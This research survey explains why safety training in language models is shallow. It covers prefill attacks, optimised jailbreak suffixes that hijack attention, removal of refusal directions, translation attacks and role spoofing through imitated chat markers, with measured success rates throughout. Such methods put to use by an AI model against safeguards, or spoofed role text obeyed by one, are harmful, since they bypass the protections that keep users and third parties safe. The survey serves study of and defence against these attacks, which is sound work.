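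Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derived a general version of this argument. Let hₜ be the expected harm of a full response given its first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. Young showed that the training signal at position t is

E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could make more likely at that position also lead to more harm. The outer average is taken over the texts the model might have written so far. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

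Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the remaining tokens cannot change the harm. Training of this kind gives no signal beyond that point, however much data the developer uses. Before it, the signal is weak wherever the next token reveals little about the eventual harm. Young also showed that, when the training pressure is small, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to the average squared change in expected harm from that position's token. This would make the divergence peak at the opening if the opening settles most of the outcome.

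The base-model results from Qi and colleagues suggest that the first few words often decide whether a model refuses. For Llama 2, opening with "I cannot" removed most of the expected harm, leaving less for the added word "fulfill" to remove. In real models, though, the point at which the outcome is settled is only approximate. Some responses in the tests of *SafeDecoding* rejected a request and then agreed to it.

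Young's simplest result assumes that training can adjust each position separately. A real model uses the same parameters at every position, so training the opening also changes later predictions. Young calculated that these side effects can be large but are uncorrelated with harm beyond the horizon. They could explain the remaining divergence of 0.5 in Llama 3.1. A high KL divergence late in a response therefore does not prove that the model can recover there, so Young recommends also measuring the probability of refusal tokens at those positions.

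Preference data may also make training focus on the start of a response. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies mostly in the early tokens. A model trained on such comparisons would learn more about how a good response starts than about how it continues.

### Autoregressive consistency

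Young's argument applies to training that scores whole responses. Lyu and colleagues explain how supervised fine-tuning and DPO could produce the same pattern, even though these methods train on every token of a refusal. They start from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken.

Lyu and colleagues use a strict formal definition. For any small number ε, there must be a position after which the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, every later token would have a probability above 99 per cent. They assume the definition holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

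The derivation first asks how much the probabilities change when the logits change. If the logit of token i rises slightly, the probability of that token rises at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the probability of another token j falls at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The table of all these rates is the softmax Jacobian, A. Its overall size, written ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lyu and colleagues show that

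‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − p(next)² < 2ε

The first step holds because the eigenvalues of A all lie between 0 and 1. Squaring such numbers can't make them larger, so the sum of their squares, which equals ‖A‖², is at most their sum, which equals 1 − Σ pᵢ². The second step keeps only the term for the next token of the training response. The last step uses the assumption that this token has a probability above 1 − ε, and the fact that 1 − (1 − ε)² is less than 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the norm of the Jacobian is below about 0.14, so small changes to the logits barely affect the probabilities when the model is almost certain of a token.

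Training doesn't set the logits directly. It changes the model's parameters, which change the logits, which change the probabilities. If C is the most that the logits can respond to a small change in the parameters, the chain rule limits the response of the probabilities to C√(2ε). Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p for each token of the refusal, and the gradient of that loss is the gradient of p divided by p. A late token therefore contributes a gradient of at most

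C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

In DPO, the gradient for a pair of responses is the difference between such contributions from the refusal and from the harmful answer, multiplied by a bounded factor, so it is also small at late positions. By this argument, although DPO shows the model a harmful answer, the model would learn little from the later parts.

Finally, Lyu and colleagues prove by induction that the result holds over a fixed number of updates if the learning rate is low enough. The first update barely changes the late predictions, so the late tokens remain almost certain, and the second update barely changes them either. The model learns to start a refusal, then finishes it much as the base model already would.

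The assumption of near-certainty is weak, because the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured were only about 0.5. At that value, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 2C, which is no longer small. When training raises a token's probability p, the push on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. An opening token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, a token at 0.5 gets 0.5, and only a token near 0.99 gets almost none.

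Late tokens are also far more numerous. Qi and colleagues quote a Llama 2 refusal that is 325 tokens long. A few hundred half-sized pushes could add up to more than a few large ones, although pushes in different directions would partly cancel. The proof therefore does not show that the opening dominates the training of real models.

Lyu and colleagues treat 0.5 as evidence for a weaker version of their claim, because several wordings can continue the same response. After "I cannot", a model may split its probability between "help with" and "assist with", and training on one of them changes the wording without changing the decision to refuse. This is plausible and fits Young's result that later changes can be unrelated to harm. However, it concerns what late training signals change, while the theorem is about their size.

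### Incomplete safety learning

In a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Bach and colleagues explain the same pattern differently. They argue that gradients weaken along a response whatever it contains. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that process it get training signals from many positions, while a late token affects few. Later predictions also depend on longer contexts, which Bach and colleagues say dilutes the signal. On this account, safety training starts to change the later parts of a response but doesn't finish.

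To find what training left unfinished, they looked for base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. These were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Responses to harmful requests with a prefilled bad start had about 45 such tokens at each of the first three positions, compared with 30 for harmless requests. At later positions, the counts were about 35 for the harmful requests and 25 for the harmless ones.

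These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models disagree, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Base-favoured tokens therefore appear wherever training has changed the model, so their presence doesn't show that the change is incomplete. In this test they were most common at the start, where training had changed the model most. Bach and colleagues also compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

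Lowering the logits of base-favoured tokens during generation gave a clearer result. With four-token prefills, it cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, with little change on most tests of general ability. This shows that later predictions affect whether the model recovers. However, the correction moved the model much further from its base version than safety training had, with a KL divergence of 10 at the start and 6 later. It may have worked by exaggerating every difference between the two models, whether or not safety training was incomplete for those tokens.

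The accounts differ on what should happen when the important choice comes late in training examples. If a late position itself weakens the training signal, a late decision should be hard to teach. If the signal depends on where the outcome is still open, as in Young's account, the largest change should occur at the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before writing a token that decides how to respond. Its KL divergence from the untrained model spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. This fits Young's account better than one based on position alone.

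The early peak in KL divergence is not inevitable. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains models to reason about safety produced a divergence that stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer, but remained low on general tasks. This shows a lasting change in what the model writes, but the model would have to be tested with a bad start to see whether it recovers from one.

### Why one short opening can be enough

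Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing only its opening. Qi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which safety training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to 0. The full answer then also has a probability of 0, even though the probability of the rest, given that first token, could still be 1. Such a model would appear perfectly safe in a test without prefills.

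In the bread example, safety training might lower the probability that the model starts the lesson from 0.7 to 0.03 but leave the probability that it finishes, once it has started, at 0.9. An optimised prefix that restores the probability of starting to 0.7 makes the recipe appear 63 per cent of the time, without the search having to optimise for flour quantities or oven temperatures. Many searches therefore aim only at a few words of agreement, which Qi and colleagues describe as an easy target to optimise.

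Their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are consistent with this. Suffixes optimised with the method of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 36.5 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests, not far below the 42.1 per cent for a five-token prefill. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different openings. Changing only the settings that control how tokens are picked also produced harmful responses to 54.9 per cent of the requests. Unusual settings make less probable openings more common, and a shallowly aligned model has little protection after such an opening.

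The same reasoning applies to disclaimers that normally open a response. If a model has learned in training to warn the reader only there, a different opening can remove the warning altogether. This is an inference, because the experiments measured harmful answers rather than disclaimers.

This view explains why changing the opening can be enough to displace a refusal, but not why text that resembles a lesson or a chat template would change the opening. In the later version of their paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) say that shallow alignment does not account for every weakness of safety training.

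A prefix also stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of the response, so it can affect the continuation directly. Prefilling the same opening with and without the prefix could test this. If the opening alone decides the outcome, harmful answers should be equally common in both cases. If they are more common with the prefix, the prefix must also affect what the model writes after the opening.

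### Refusals lost late in a response

The main objection is that a model can stop refusing long after it has started a refusal. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at random points, added a short piece of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. In the bread example, the response might begin "I cannot help with bread recipes, because I was not designed for baking", and the added words might be "To make the dough, first mix". The model still has the refusal in its context, but has to continue from the added words.

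Lyu and colleagues tested a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that they had further fine-tuned on ordinary refusals. With 25 added tokens, the attack succeeded 76.6 per cent of the time after a partial refusal and 75.3 per cent at the start of the response. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8 and 84.3 per cent. The partial refusal did not measurably protect the model. They counted an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so the absolute rates may be too high, but they used the same rule for both positions.

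They conclude that depth is not the underlying problem. A model tends to continue whatever it is currently writing, and the start of the response is only one place where harmful text can appear. They express this with a margin that applies at any point:

margin = log P(harmful continuation | text so far) − log P(refusal | text so far)

The margin is the log-odds of continuing the harmful answer rather than refusing. It becomes large early in a response that opens with harmful text, and later when harmful text is inserted partway through. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings. It failed 3.8 per cent of the time when 25 harmful tokens came first, but 18.4 per cent of the time when they came after part of a refusal.

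The objection doesn't refute the findings of Qi and colleagues, because shallow alignment also predicts the late failures. If later predictions stay close to those of the base model, a harmful passage should be dangerous wherever it appears. The results do count against the stronger idea that a response is safe once its first few words are. They also suggest that ordinary language training teaches models to stay consistent with the preceding text, and that safety training mostly changes the opening words because it relies on this consistency to finish refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similar dependence on prefilled words in a model without safety training, which supports the first of these suggestions.

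With optimised prefixes, the model is still most likely to fail at the start of its response. A prefix can't insert words into the middle of a response the way Lyu and colleagues did. It can only make the model more likely to write them, and the model normally has to get past its opening refusal first. Consistency also helps safety in most conversations because it keeps the model refusing once it has started, and it helps ordinary answers stay on topic. Training therefore has to teach the model to break off harmful answers without making it abandon harmless ones.

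## The view that the model recognises harm but the recognition does not decide the answer

If safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response, something in the model must still determine when those words are an apology. Researchers have looked for it in the activations a model computes while reading the prompt. These activations often differ between harmful and harmless requests, even when the model goes on to answer the harmful ones. On the second view, the decision to refuse depends on a partly separate signal, which other text can weaken or outweigh. Here, "recognise" means only that a probe can read harmfulness from the activations, whether or not the model understands or disapproves of the harm.

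### The refusal direction

At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. To find a direction linked to refusal, researchers average the vectors for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), scaled to length 1

The dot product a · r measures how far an activation a lies along this direction. Suppose activations in the invented model that refuses bread recipes have only two numbers, and average (4, 5) for bread requests and (1, 1) for other cooking requests. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Bread requests then score 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4 on average, and other cooking requests score 1.4.

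In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the intervention changed the models' behaviour.

It is less clear what the direction represents. In such a comparison, the model refuses the harmful requests and not the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of both.

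### One direction or several

Later work found more than one direction that affects refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for cones of these directions. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. The paper reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

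Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

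Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. The directions differed more when they were removed. Without the direction computed from safety refusals, models rarely refused on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

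A single direction may also not be enough to explain safety refusals in some newer models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed one, three or five directions from Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests to which the models then agreed and gave harmful information, according to a judge.

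| Model | No direction removed | One removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate of the two larger models, so general disruption did not cause the increases. In the smallest model, removing random directions raised compliance from 22 to 45 per cent, which makes its results harder to interpret.

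Size is probably not the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, an older model that does not write out its reasoning, removing just one direction gave a rate of 77 per cent. In the 14B model, removing five gave a rate of only 19 per cent, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell for reasons Winninger could not explain. When he added directions instead of removing them, only the first clearly produced refusals in Qwen3 8B. The second produced some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the others had little or no effect. The extra directions may therefore support refusal without being able to start it.

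*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews this dispute and notes that even when a model represents refusal in several dimensions, removing one may be enough to suppress it. Whether any of these directions represents harm rather than refusal matters more for explaining how prefixes work.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the model's recognition of harm from its refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers. The model has seen the full request at both positions, and only template tokens lie between them.

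Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so these cases cannot show whether activations reflect harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. They checked whether the activations for these mistakes were closer to those for correctly refused harmful requests or correctly accepted harmless ones.

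At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model later accepted lay near other harmful requests. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so those same requests lay near harmless ones. In the bread example, the activations for a bread request that the model accepts would resemble those for other bread requests at its last word, and those for soup requests at the end of the template. The refusal signal therefore seems to form mainly over the template tokens, and deleting those tokens can stop a model from refusing.

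Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions did different things. The researchers needed a test in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different answers.

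Zhao and colleagues solved this by asking the model about a request instead of making the request. In their example, a user wants to make a cake, and the model has to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. It normally replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

The first result is more convincing because the direction both produced "Certainly" and made the model refuse ordinary requests. A push towards refusing would not explain the "Certainly", and a general push towards agreement would not explain the refusals. Together, they fit a change in how harmful the request appears to the model. The second result is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a typical refusal word. A harmful request separates the two possibilities, because the correct answer is then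 "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer to "No" there too, so that direction seems to promote refusal words even when they deny any harm.

The same measurements offer an explanation of how some attacks work. Several kinds of prompt written to get past safety training produced a low refusal signal, but for some of them the harmfulness signal remained high. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also changed the harmfulness signal very little. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal, and it correctly classified 75 per cent of the persuasion prompts tested on Qwen2. The figure for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, was 17.8 per cent. The harmfulness signal was therefore often still present when the model answered.

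### What a prefill leaves unchanged

A prefill allows a cleaner test because it changes the response without changing the prompt. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon used prefills to study four small chat models from three families. He trained a linear probe on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, using harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions. He then started each model's response with a short phrase of agreement and recorded whether the model refused.

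| Model | Refusals without the prefill (%) | Refusals with the prefill (%) | Mean harm score of the requests it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 3 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98 | 5 | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63 | 0 | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100 | 0 | 0.907 |

The harm score is the probe's output, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. In the smallest Qwen model, the requests that it answered under the prefill had a mean score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for the harmful requests that it refused without the prefill and 0.055 for harmless requests.

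The probe must give the same score with or without the prefill, as Kwon states. The model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so a prefill that comes after the prompt cannot change the activations at the prompt's last token, where the probe is applied. The experiment does show that the score was high to begin with, and that the requests the models answered did not have unusually low scores.

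The full prefill left too few refusals to show whether the harm signal still had any influence. With a weaker, less committed opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The length of the request and the number of alarming words barely predicted whether the model refused. The harm signal seems to make refusal more likely, but a strong enough opening outweighs it.

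Kwon also checked whether refusals in the 1.5B model depend on harm or only on alarming vocabulary. The model refused every harmful request in the test, with or without words from a list of trigger terms. But it also refused 59 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 8 per cent of ordinary ones. Kim and Kim's model made the same kind of mistake when it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Surface features can therefore cause a refusal, although harmful requests are also refused without them.

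Larger models gave the same overall result, but the prefill was less effective. Refusals fell from 98 to 24 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 15 per cent in the 14B Phi-3-medium. Most of the detailed experiments used only the 1.5B Qwen model, with some repeated on Phi-3-mini. All these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

### Restoring the harm signal

If the model complies because the harm signal has too little influence on the response, strengthening the signal there should bring refusals back. Kwon added the harm direction to the activations at different positions within the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

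| Where the harm signal was added | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41 |
| First half | 42 |
| Second half, at double strength | 6 |
| A single token at the start | 9 |

Adding the signal to the first half of the positions was as effective as adding it to all of them, while adding it to the second half did almost nothing. But the first half included the prefilled words, which were essential. Adding the signal only to tokens the model generated itself brought refusals back for at most 3 per cent of requests. The experiment therefore locates the effect in the forced opening and the few words after it, but it did not test anything beyond the first 18 generated tokens.

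Disturbing the activations can also interrupt a harmful answer without restoring anything specific to harm. When Kwon replaced the full activations at the start of the response with those from harmful prompts, the model refused every time, but activations from harmless prompts had the same effect. Adding only the harm direction restored refusals for 48 per cent of requests in one experiment, against an average of 14 per cent for random directions of the same length. But individual random directions restored refusals for anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent of requests, so general disruption could account for part of the recovery.

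A broader intervention worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied under the prefill, then added that difference early in the response. On requests he had not used for the measurement, refusals rose from almost zero to 74 per cent, while a random vector of the same length restored none. In Phi-3-mini, the refusal rates were 69 per cent with the measured difference and 2 per cent with a random vector. A refusing model's state thus contains more than a harm signal, which is consistent with the evidence for several refusal directions.

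This still does not explain why the prefill affects the response so strongly. It may switch off a safety mechanism, or the model may simply continue the text it has been given. To distinguish between these explanations, Kwon blocked attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, between the prefill and the first few generated tokens. In the 1.5B chat model, refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and the share of responses with harmful content fell from 51 to 18 per cent. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

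He then repeated the test on the base version, which had no safety training to switch off. The share of harmful responses fell from 64 to 25 per cent, but stayed at 64 per cent when he blocked the same amount of attention elsewhere. In the 7B base model, the share fell from 68 to 30 per cent. Most of the prefill's effect therefore appears to come from ordinary continuation, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency.

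Safety training affected where probability went when blocking attention made the harmful continuation less likely. The chat model moved about eight times as much of that probability to refusal tokens as the base model did. In the 7B chat model, however, blocking attention reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals.

The prefill results support both this view and the first one. The harm signal was strong before the response began, and the opening words outweighed it. These results do not show that an optimised prefix works the same way, because a prefix sits in the prompt and can change the harm signal itself.

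### How suffixes weaken the refusal signal

Most research on optimised prompts concerns suffixes. A suffix found for one request often works on others, a property called transfer. If suffixes worked by containing a hidden reference to the original subject, they should transfer mainly to similar requests, whereas the subject should matter less if they weaken a general refusal signal.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, compared these possibilities in four models. For each model they produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations. They measured how far the suffix moved the activations away from refusal:

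push = a(request) · r − a(request with suffix) · r

In the bread example, a suffix that lowers a request's score from 6.4 to 3.0 has a push of 3.4. Ball and colleagues also measured each request's refusal score without a suffix, and movement at right angles to the refusal direction.

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to transfer. In an analysis of the push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 1B, 13 in Qwen 2.5 3B, 18 in Vicuna 13B and 35 in Llama 2 7B. By contrast, similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in success.

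The three measures and their interactions accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in Qwen, 59 per cent in Llama 2 and 50 per cent in Vicuna, but only 19 per cent in Llama 3.2. The push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal score mattered more. Movement at right angles to refusal had a smaller effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two.

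These results are mainly correlations. The evidence was weaker when Ball and colleagues intervened on the requests by having Vicuna reword them, which changed their refusal scores. Rewordings with higher scores tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation between the change in refusal score and the change in attack success was only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. A low refusal score therefore helps to predict an attack's success but does not determine it.

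The result also does not show whether the model recognises the harm. Ball and colleagues computed their direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it may combine harm and refusal. A suffix could lower a request's score on this direction by making the request look harmless to the model, or by suppressing the refusal while the model still recognises the harm.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

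In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how a suffix influences the response. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

They blocked attention between the suffix and different later parts of the text in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the connection from the suffix to the template tokens just before the response, and no other connection was consistently essential. When they copied the attention output at those template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one for the same request, the failed attack usually succeeded. The last few tokens of the prompt can therefore carry most of the suffix's effect,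 and Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at these same tokens.

To measure which part of the prompt had the most influence there, Ben-Tov and colleagues divided the attention output at the last template token into contributions from earlier tokens. If c is the contribution of one part of the prompt and y is the total, that part's dominance is

dominance = (c · y) / (y · y)

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (0, 1), for a total of (3, 4). The suffix then has a dominance of 21/25 = 0.84, and the request has 0.16.

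Optimised suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, which included random words, formatting instructions and hand-written instructions to comply. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the attention output, and the request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the relationship was clearest. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found the correlation when they looked only at attacks that had ended in a refusal, so it was not just a by-product of success.

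An optimised suffix can affect what the model writes after an agreeable opening, even though it was optimised only to produce that opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled the opening themselves, optimised suffixes still produced more harmful answers than meaningless filler did. Most of these attacks still failed when the researchers blocked the suffix's connection to the template tokens. The suffix's dominance over those tokens therefore seems to do more than produce the opening, which is the only role the first explanation would suggest.

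Reducing this dominance also reduced the attacks' success. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1 per cent of contributions from the user's text to the final template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. The success rate on a set of attacks fell from about 60 per cent to 9 per cent for Gemma 2, 16 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and 24 per cent for Llama 3.1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than one percentage point.

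It is uncertain whether text that imitates a lesson or heading works in this way. The suffixes in these experiments looked like random text, and hand-written instructions to comply did not dominate attention as much. An optimised prefix written in ordinary language might leave the request's contribution largely unchanged and alter the response through a different mechanism.

### Whether recognition survives a changed prompt

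A language model processes text from left to right, so a suffix cannot change the activations at the words of the request before it. Any harm signal in those activations remains, although the model may no longer use it at later tokens. An optimised prefix comes before the request and can change the activations at every word of it. Evidence that harm recognition survives a suffix therefore does not establish that it survives a prefix.

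Experiments on changed prompts have given mixed results. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) broke activations down into features, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. In two models, features linked to refusal weakened when hand-written attacks succeeded and changed little when the model still refused. Features linked to harm behaved differently in the two models. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks left the harm signal intact and others suppressed it, and that the signal could return while the model was writing a harmful answer.

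Translation can leave a model able to recognise harm but not refuse, or it can disrupt the recognition itself. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, gave three models matched harmful and harmless requests in 18 languages. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, probes could still separate the two kinds of request well, but the models often answered the harmful ones. Ifebi and colleagues explain this as a harm signal too weak to reach the threshold for refusal. For example, if the bread model needs a refusal score above 4, a translated request that scores 3 gets an answer even though it scores higher than a soup request. They concluded that the harm signal itself collapsed when they wrote some languages in a different alphabet.

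The first of these findings is weaker evidence of recognition than it may seem, because Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language. High accuracy shows that the activations differ in some way between harmful and harmless requests in that language. It does not show that the model represents the difference as it does in English, or that refusal could use it. In the languages with the least training data, the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to the English ones.

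Using a single probe for every prompt creates the opposite problem. Kwon's probe gave harmful AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but harmful requests from a differently worded set only 0.49. A low score after a prefix could therefore mean either that the model no longer recognises the harm or that the probe works poorly on the new wording. Training the probe on more varied harmful requests helped it detect more of them, but also raised the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flagged because they sound dangerous from 12 to 64 per cent.

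A fairer test would put the same prefix before harmful and harmless requests and compare the activations for the two kinds of request at the end of the request and again at the end of the template. For the bread model, the prefix might be a worksheet heading placed before requests for bread and for soup. If the activations for bread and soup were as distinct at the end of the request as they were without the heading, but similar at the end of the template, the model would have recognised the bread request but failed to act on that recognition. If they were already similar at the end of the request, the heading would have changed how the model read the request.

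## The view that the model judges who is speaking by style

The last tokens of the chat template, just before the response, carry much of the refusal signal. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered there, a weakness they call template-anchored safety alignment. If a few formatting tokens affect refusals this much, text that resembles them might affect refusals too. On this view, a model infers who wrote a text partly from how it sounds and looks, so it can treat an imitation as if it came from the role being imitated.

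### The template between request and response

In Llama 3's template, five tokens separate the request from the response: a marker that ends the user's message, two header markers with the word "assistant" between them, and a blank line. These tokens are the same in every prompt, but they can carry information about the request, unlike the template tokens before it.

Leong and colleagues studied six chat models with two to nine billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length. They looked at the attention heads, the units in each layer that copy information from earlier tokens. At the last token of the prompt, harmful requests tended to shift attention from the request to the template. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to "assistant" when the request was harmful. On average, the template's share of attention rose by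 only 0.045 in Llama 3 8B and 0.025 in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, most of the attention lost by the request went to the first token of the prompt.

Leong and colleagues also intervened on the models, because attention alone doesn't show what determines whether a model complies. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information that attention heads read from the template with the corresponding information from a harmless request. A probe on the final activations estimated whether the model would comply. Changing only a few heads moved the estimate strongly towards compliance. Replacing the information read from the request instead moved it much less in most models, even with many heads changed.

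The wording of the request can still matter. The template tokens already hold information about it, and replacing only what the heads read from the request leaves that information in place. In the bread example, swapping "bread" for "soup" only at the request would have little effect if the template tokens already held the refusal signal for bread.

Leong and colleagues then kept the template replacement in place while the models wrote full responses to harmful requests. The models complied about as often as under three established attacks, and sometimes more often, even though the prompt's wording had not changed. One response began "A simple math problem!", which probably leaked from the harmless request, and then answered the harmful one. The template information therefore seems to affect the opening most, while the model can still get the subject from the request.

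They also tried to make safety depend less on the template. They used a harm probe taken from the template to monitor the response, and added the harmfulness direction to the activations when the probe detected harm. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rates of the three attacks fell from 62–94 per cent to 0–12 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, the two attacks that had worked fell from 30 and 57 per cent to 3 and 16 per cent. The paper gives no results for harmless requests, so the method may also cause needless refusals. The results support the idea that the safety signal can be useful later in a response, but the method does not change the model's reliance on the template.

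When a request to Gemma 2 2B ended with a quotation mark, the activations at that mark also carried harm information that affected the refusal decision. Leong and colleagues suggest that punctuation at the end of a prompt can extend the template region, though they tested this on only one pair of requests. The result does not explain how a refusal disappears, because the quotation mark passed the harm signal on.

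It also applies less directly to an optimised prefix, because the imitation template tokens come before the request and so can't encode information about it. They could still change how the model processes the request and the real template, for example by making it treat part of the user's message as someone else's text.

### Why typed markers are not the real ones

Chat systems guard against the simplest form of imitation, which is typing the characters that represent a special token. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, the software splits those characters into several ordinary tokens, and only the template can insert the real marker. A model could therefore identify every sender by finding the latest real marker that opens a message and reading the role after it. Edelman and colleagues constructed a transformer (the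 type of network behind most language models) with only two layers that follows this rule.

A model may not learn to identify roles by their markers alone, because training seldom requires it. In ordinary conversations, user messages are written in a user's style and appear between user markers, so either cue predicts the role. Before special tokens were used to mark roles, people wrote "User:" and "Assistant:" in their prompts to make a base model answer a question. A base model that has learned to continue such transcripts probably responds to plain-text labels before a developer introduces special tokens.

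### Role probes

Because markers and style usually match, it is also hard to measure which one a model uses to identify the speaker. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could identify the user's messages from either. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, separated the two by putting identical passages of web text inside the markers for system, user, assistant and tool text, and for the model's own reasoning. They then trained linear probes to predict the role from the activations at each token. The wording was the same inside every set of markers, so the probes could learn only from the effects of the markers.

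They applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning text an average 85 per cent probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the assistant's. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning text still scored 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning text scored 85 per cent as reasoning and 2 per cent as user text.

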